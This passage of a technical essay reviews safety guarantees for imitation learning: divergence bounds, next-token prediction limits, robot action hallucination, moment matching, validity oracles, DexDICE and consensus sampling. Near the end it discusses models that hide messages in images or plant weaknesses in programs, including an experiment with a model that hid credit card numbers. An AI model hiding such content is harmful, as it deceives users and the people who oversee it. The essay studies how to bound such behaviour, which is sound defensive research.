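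An imitator can achieve support containment without any statistics by finding past invoices identical to the current one and copying a clerk's recorded decision, chosen at random. It can then do only what some clerk has done with an identical invoice. But it has nothing to copy when no past invoice matches, and Hanneke, Kamath and colleagues (2018), in *Actively Avoiding Nonsense in Generative Models*, dismiss returning random training examples as overfitting. A useful imitator has to extrapolate, so any guarantee for it depends on assumptions about how it does so.

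### Divergences that need the human's own probabilities

A developer can compute the imitator's probability for any action, but sees only which actions people chose. This is enough to estimate log loss, and Ke and colleagues describe forward KL as the only divergence in their framework that they can measure. But log loss is forward KL plus the demonstrator's entropy, which nobody knows, so a log loss of 0.8 nats per invoice could mean that the clerks are unpredictable or that the model imitates them poorly.

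Reverse KL and max-divergence both depend on H(x) for everything the imitator does, including actions that no recorded person took. Suppose an imitator redirects one invoice in a thousand and otherwise matches the clerks. If the clerks redirect one in a billion, its reverse KL is about 0.013 and its max-divergence is 13.8. If they never redirect any, both are infinite. Records of a million invoices handled by the clerks will almost certainly show no redirections in either case, so no calculation from those records can give a finite upper bound that holds in both.

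To establish a likelihood-ratio bound, P(x) ≤ C·H(x), the developer needs evidence that people do x often enough to put a lower limit on H(x). If one clerk in the million invoices took an unusual action, its human probability is at least 5 × 10⁻⁸, with 95% confidence. An imitator that takes the action once in a million invoices is then at most about 20 times as likely to take it as a clerk. If no clerk took it, the lower limit is zero and C could be infinite.

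Ke and colleagues estimate divergences by training a network to distinguish human samples from the imitator's. Apart from sampling error, the estimate never exceeds the true divergence, so a low value might mean that the imitator is close to the human or that the network is weak. For reverse KL, the ideal network's output has no upper limit, and they warn that learning it may take exponentially many samples. They also point out that finite samples can't give a tight upper bound. Without assumptions about the expert or the learner, nobody can estimate the support accurately, and the only upper bound is infinity.

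One suggested practical remedy is to add random noise to both the human's and the imitator's actions, which keeps the divergence finite and makes training easier. But the divergence then compares their noisy behaviour. If the noise alone would redirect one invoice in a thousand, an imitator that redirects one in a thousand even without noise will be hard to distinguish from the human.

They also consider an expert the learner can consult in the situations it reaches. This solves the problem if the expert is a program that reports its probabilities. A person only gives a choice, so a developer would have to ask billions of times to learn whether that person would do something one time in a billion.

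### When no available model matches the human

The Hellinger guarantee for log-loss training avoids some of these difficulties by assuming realizability. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) studies what happens when that assumption fails. The approximation factor is how many times larger the trained model's squared Hellinger distance from the demonstrator can be than that of the best model in the class, once the data are plentiful.

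For ordinary next-step prediction with log loss, this factor grows with the number of steps, T. To see why, suppose a day consists of 10,000 decisions and developers can choose between two models of a clerk.

- The good model is perfect except on one day in 10,000, when the clerk follows an unusual routine. On those days it gives each of the clerk's actions a tenth of the correct probability. Its squared Hellinger distance is about 0.0002, but its forward KL is 10⁻⁴ × 10,000 × ln 10, or about 2.3 nats.
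- The bad model copies the clerk on 11% of days and does something disastrous on the other 89%. Its forward KL is 2.2 nats.

With enough data, log loss selects the bad model. The good model makes errors on very few days, but the penalty for each of those days grows with the length of the day.

Rohatgi and colleagues prove that the factor for log loss is at most on the order of (T·ln W)/δ, where δ is the failure probability and W is the largest ratio of the human's probability for an action to a candidate model's. They remove the 1/δ by training models on several separate parts of the data and choosing among them with a more robust test. They can also remove W by mixing the demonstrator's probabilities into the loss, which is possible when a small model copies a large one but not when a model copies a person.

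Neither change removes the dependence on T. Any method that fits the steps one after another can lose a factor of order T, even if it knows the demonstrator's probabilities exactly. The proof of this general result uses an example in which the best model's squared distance is only 2^(−T). At 100 steps, multiplying a distance this small by 100 would be harmless. Rohatgi and colleagues leave open whether a stronger example exists. Their separate result for log loss applies to errors of ordinary size.

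The ρ-estimator, a statistical method, reduces the factor to a constant. It compares two models on each whole recorded history by taking r, the square root of the ratio of their probabilities, and computing (r−1)/(r+1). This score lies between −1 and 1, so one unusual history can't outweigh thousands of normal ones. For each model, the method finds the highest total score that any other model gets against it, then picks the model for which this is lowest. Comparing every pair of models is impractical for large classes.

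Rohatgi and colleagues then asked whether a faster algorithm could do as well. They studied models that choose each token with a softmax over a weighted sum of fixed features. Under a standard cryptographic assumption, no polynomial-time algorithm can make the factor grow more slowly than every power of T, though this does not rule out a factor such as √T. When there are only two tokens, they can reduce the factor from T to T/K by learning K steps at a time, but the running time rises steeply with K. When K is the cube root of T, the running time is already more than polynomial, though less than exponential.

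Even with a factor of 1, the best model's own error would remain. If that model's squared distance from the clerks is 10⁻⁴, the guarantee allows it to cause, in one history out of 10,000, an event that no clerk would cause, and more data would not change this. The online imitator has a similar weakness, since its protection depends on the true demonstrator being on its list.

### Separated safe options

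A model's architecture can make support containment impossible. In *Action Hallucination in Generative Vision-Language-Action Models*, Soh and Lim (2026) analyse robot policies that take images and an instruction as input and turn random noise into a movement. They call a movement an action hallucination if it violates physical or environmental constraints. Many such policies are continuous, so a small change in the noise produces a small change in the movement.

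In the earlier example, drivers pass a tree on the left or the right. If a continuous policy imitates them by steering left for some noise values and right for others, then gradually changing the noise from one kind of value to the other also changes the steering gradually. Somewhere in between, the car heads for the tree. Nearby noise values also send it into the tree, and together they have positive probability, so the policy must sometimes hit the tree even if no driver ever has.

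Soh and Lim also give a lower limit on how often. Suppose the noise follows a standard normal distribution, the safe options are at least 2W apart, and one unit of noise changes the action by at most L. If the policy uses safe option i with probability pᵢ, its probability of a forbidden action is at least

Σ [Φ(Φ⁻¹(pᵢ) + W/L) − pᵢ],

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The full theorem requires the limit L only for typical noise values and subtracts the probability of the others. Each safe option needs a border of forbidden actions around it, and the formula adds up the sizes of the borders.

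If a policy uses two options equally often, its lowest possible forbidden rate is 1 − 2Φ(−W/L). This is 8% if W/L is 0.1 and 0.8% if it is 0.01. If W/L is 0.1 but the policy uses one option only 1% of the time, the minimum falls to about 0.7%. It reaches zero if the policy never uses that option.

These policies therefore can't combine full coverage with support containment. Soh and Lim emphasise that more data and better training don't remove the conflict. Making the policy's output change more abruptly as the noise varies reduces the problem, but smooth policies are usually easier to train. Soh and Lim ran small experiments with diffusion and flow-matching models, two common ways of generating robot movements, and found that the rate of forbidden actions rose roughly in proportion to the number of options.

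A policy can avoid this result by first making a discrete choice, such as left or right, and then generating a continuous movement for that choice. The result also doesn't apply directly to payment clerks or language models, which already choose from a discrete list and for which the usual obstacle is the softmax.

Precise tasks create another difficulty for continuous policies. When a robot inserts a peg into a hole, the safe movements form a thin region. If three coordinates must be precise, making the tolerance ten times tighter requires the policy to concentrate its probability a thousand times more densely there. Soh and Lim show that generating the movement through repeated refinement helps, because the number of steps grows only with the logarithm of the precision.

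### Matching averages

Moment matching compares averages, which developers can estimate from samples, instead of probabilities. A moment is the average of some function of behaviour, such as the amount of money that leaves the company per invoice. The developer chooses a class of functions and trains the imitator to nearly match the human average for every function in the class. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2021) show in *Of Moments and Matching* that many imitation methods fit this description. Some match averages of immediate rewards, and others match averages of action values, which include the later consequences of an action. The paper derives a performance bound for each family.

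If the imitator's average differs from the human's by at most ε for every function in the class, and the true cost of an action is one of those functions, then the imitator's average cost exceeds the human's by at most ε. The developer doesn't need to know which function is the true cost. *Minimax Optimal Online Imitation Learning via Replay Estimation* (2022) gives a bound for the class of all functions that lie between −1 and 1 at each step, in an environment with S states. With N recorded histories of T steps, the imitator's expected total reward falls short of the human's by at most a constant times T·√(S/N). With 100 states, a million histories and 10 steps, that is 0.1 times the constant, out of a possible total of 10.

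Costs outside the class have no such limit. Suppose the company matches the share of invoices paid on time and the total amount paid. A redirected payment still counts toward both averages, so an imitator could match them perfectly while redirecting every payment.

Adding a function that equals 1 for a redirected payment and 0 otherwise helps, but the guarantee becomes P(redirect) ≤ H(redirect) + ε, and the additive allowance ε means this isn't support containment. Assigning a large loss B to each redirection doesn't shrink the allowance. If a record of n invoices contains no redirections, it shows only that the clerks' average loss is below 3B/n, and dividing by B to get back to a probability gives 3/n again.

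### Asking which outputs are bad

Developers often know things the demonstrations don't show, such as which outputs are unacceptable. Hanneke and colleagues assume that the learner can use an oracle to check whether any output is invalid. The oracle might be a program that checks whether a formula compiles, or a person who reviews payments. The learner should fit the human data almost as well as the best fully valid model in its class, while producing invalid outputs with probability at most ε₂.

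This is very hard for a proper learner, which must return a model from the class it started with. In one example from Hanneke and colleagues, each model outputs 0 half the time and a particular nonzero number the rest of the time. The human data consist only of zeros, and just one of the nonzero numbers is valid. A proper learner has to find that number by trial and error. An improper learner, which may return a model outside the class, can return one that always outputs 0.

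Proper learning can provably require exponentially many queries, even for uniform distributions over boxes. The constant in the exponent is small, so the proven minimum is only about 50 queries with 1,000 yes-or-no features, but it rises to about 6 × 10¹⁹ with 10,000.

Their improper algorithm needs only polynomially many:

1. Find the model that best fits the human data among those that can't produce any output already known to be invalid.
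2. Draw many outputs from this model and submit them to the oracle.
3. If all are valid, return the model. Otherwise, add the invalid ones to the list and repeat.
4. If a fixed number of rounds passes without success, choose one round's model at random. Draw an output from it, and keep the output only if some later round's model could also have produced it. Otherwise, return an output known to be valid.

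The filter in step 4 works because every later model had to avoid all the invalid outputs already found. If the chosen model often produced invalid outputs that a later one could also produce, the sampling in step 2 would almost certainly have found one, and the algorithm would have excluded the later model. The filter also has little effect on accuracy, because it removes a given output only if the algorithm happens to choose the last round in which that output appeared, which is unlikely when there are many rounds.

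The number of queries is on the order of M²·ln|Q|/(ε₁²·ε₂), where M is the maximum loss, ε₁ the allowed extra loss and |Q| the number of models. With M = 10, ε₁ = 0.1, ln|Q| = 100 and ε₂ = 0.001, this is about a billion queries, ignoring constant factors. Reducing ε₂ to one in a billion raises the number of queries to about 10¹⁵.

*Distribution Learning with Valid Outputs Beyond the Worst-Case* (Rittler and Chaudhuri, 2024) gives better results under more favourable assumptions. If the true distribution is in the class and the learner minimises log loss, the number of samples it needs depends only weakly on how strict the validity requirement is. If the valid outputs form a region of limited complexity, a small number of queries often suffices.

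The developer can also use an oracle to test a finished imitator. By the 3/n rule, if none of three billion outputs is invalid, the imitator's rate of invalid outputs is below one in a billion. Testing that many outputs is impossible with clerks but feasible with a fast imitator and an automatic check, such as whether someone verified the receiving account. The test doesn't use H, so the developer needs no assumption about the clerks. It establishes the *seldom* claim for one kind of event, provided that the test inputs resemble real ones and the oracle detects the harm.

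### Separate demonstrations of safety and skill

*DexDICE* (Seo, Shyn and colleagues, 2026) uses a different kind of extra information. It starts with two sets of demonstrations, one safe but possibly slow and the other skilled but possibly dangerous. It then looks for the policy with the lowest reverse KL from the skilled demonstrator, among policies that do only what the safe demonstrator might do. The safe demonstrations determine which actions are allowed, but not how often the policy should take them.

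To estimate which actions are allowed, they train a classifier to distinguish the safe demonstrations from a larger unlabelled collection. An action in a given situation counts as allowed if its score exceeds a threshold. They set the threshold so that the classifier rejects less than a fraction κ of the safe demonstrations, with κ = 0.01 in the main experiments.

They prove that, with probability at least 1−δ, the ideal policy that obeys this restriction never enters the unsafe region. This guarantee seems stronger than a limited sample alone can support because it also relies on the theorem's assumptions.

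- Everything in the safe demonstrator's support must actually be safe.
- The classifier's error must be small for every combination of situation and action, including ones absent from the sample.
- The demonstrations used to set the threshold must be independent draws from the safe demonstrator's behaviour.
- Safe actions must be clearly separable from unsafe ones, except for a small share that κ must be large enough to cover.

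The method depends most on the second and fourth assumptions. An action that the safe demonstrator takes one time in a billion has almost the same ideal score as one it would never take, so the method rejects both. It gives up some coverage of rare safe behaviour to avoid having to establish which rare behaviour is safe. This is sensible if the common safe actions are enough for the task.

The deployed policy doesn't satisfy the theorem, however, because it chooses actions from a bell curve, which gives every action some probability. Seo and colleagues report that moving each proposed action to a nearby allowed one greatly reduces the mismatch but can't always eliminate it, because some situations may have no allowed action.

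In tests on 38 simulated tasks with ten demonstrations of each kind, the method kept average costs within the limit on 31 tasks and had the highest return of any safe method, counting ties, on 19. A version that penalised divergence from the safe demonstrator, instead of restricting support, stayed within the limit on 32 tasks but was the best safe method on only 9. The support restriction therefore improved performance more than safety. The method's average costs were still around two-thirds of the limit, so its policies entered unsafe states.

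The researchers also trained a wheeled robot from 114 joystick runs by one operator, including ten cautious runs and ten aggressive ones. The robot reached its goal in all ten trials without coming too close to an obstacle, in 16.9 seconds on average. A robot trained only on the cautious runs took 36 seconds and succeeded eight times. Ten trials without a violation show only that the probability of a violation in a trial is below about 26%, with 95% confidence.

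### Comparing several models

A model could hide a message in an ordinary-looking image or plant a weakness in a long program. Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025) note in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* that detecting this is provably infeasible in some cases. Instead of inspecting outputs, their method uses the probabilities of several models. It requires some of the models to be safe, but nobody has to know which ones.

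The algorithm takes k models, at least s of which are safe, and a maximum number of rounds, R. In each round, it does the following.

1. It picks one of the k models at random and draws an output from it.
2. It computes the probability that each of the k models gives to this output.
3. It accepts the output with a probability equal to the average of the s lowest values divided by the average of all k.

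If it accepts nothing in R rounds, it abstains.

Suppose a company has three imitators of its clerks. Two each redirect one invoice in a billion, and the third has a fault and redirects half of them. Picking an imitator at random for each invoice would redirect about 17% of invoices. With s = 2, consensus sampling almost always rejects a proposed redirection, because the average of the two lowest probabilities of redirecting is one in a billion. With ten rounds, it redirects at most one invoice in a hundred million.

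The proof is short. The algorithm proposes an output y with a probability equal to the average of all k values, then accepts it with the ratio in step 3. The product is the average of the s lowest values, so this is the probability of returning y in a given round. Over R rounds, the probability is at most R times as large. Now add this up over any set of unsafe outputs. For each output, the s lowest values add up to no more than the values from any fixed group of s models, including the s that are safest overall. Therefore

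Q(A) ≤ R × the average of P(A) over the s safest models,

for every event A, where Q is the distribution of the algorithm's outputs.

The method produces answers only if the models' output probabilities overlap. Let Z be the sum, over all outputs, of the average of the s lowest probabilities. The algorithm abstains with probability (1−Z)^R, where R is the maximum number of rounds. Suppose two of three models are safe, and the smaller of their two probabilities for each output, summed over all outputs, is 0.2. Then Z is at least 0.1, and keeping abstentions below 1% requires an R of up to 44, which raises the risk bound to as much as 44 times the safe models' average risk. Two good language models may almost never give similar probabilities to the same long text, because small differences in wording accumulate. Kalai and colleagues call this a crucial limitation, and expect the method to work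 better for short or tightly specified answers. Their bound on the abstention rate also requires a majority of the models to be safe.

In their image experiment, two sources were ordinary copies of the same image model, and the third hid a fictitious credit card number in each picture. Picking a source at random would return a picture with a hidden number a third of the time. Over 30 prompts, consensus sampling never returned one. It abstained on 37% of prompts with one round and on none with four. The ordinary sources overlapped completely, and the unsafe one gave probability 1 to its own picture, which made it easy to reject. With only 30 prompts, the 95% confidence interval for the unsafe rate runs up to 12%. In a larger simulation with random 64-bit strings, longer hidden messages were less likely to get through, as expected.

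The guarantee bounds a likelihood ratio relative to other models, not to people. If each of the s safe imitators satisfies P(A) ≤ C·H(A), then Q(A) ≤ R·C·H(A), and the developer doesn't have to know which imitators are safe. But human data can't establish that any imitator satisfies the first inequality. A mistake that all the imitators share can also appear in the output. The bound applies to one response at a time, so the risk can accumulate over many responses.

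*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025), released that December, changes the algorithm so that it never abstains. When every round fails, it looks again at the rejected outputs that came closest to acceptance and returns the one with the highest total probability under the models that favour it most. This adds a term to the risk bound:

R × the average risk of the safe models + (1−Z)^R·ρ,

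where ρ is the probability that this last step returns something unsafe. The extra term is small only if Z is well above 1/R. The paper assumes that a majority of the models is safe and argues that Z is then always positive. This isn't true in general, since Z is zero for three models that never produce the same output. Even when Z is positive, a value of one in a million would leave the final step deciding nearly every answer if R were 100.

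In the paper's simulations, 77% of the new algorithm's answers came from safe models, but it returned answers from unsafe models for about 23% of requests. The original algorithm abstained on 76% of requests and returned answers from safe models for 13% and from unsafe models for 12%. The original is therefore safer if a person can handle the requests it abstains on.
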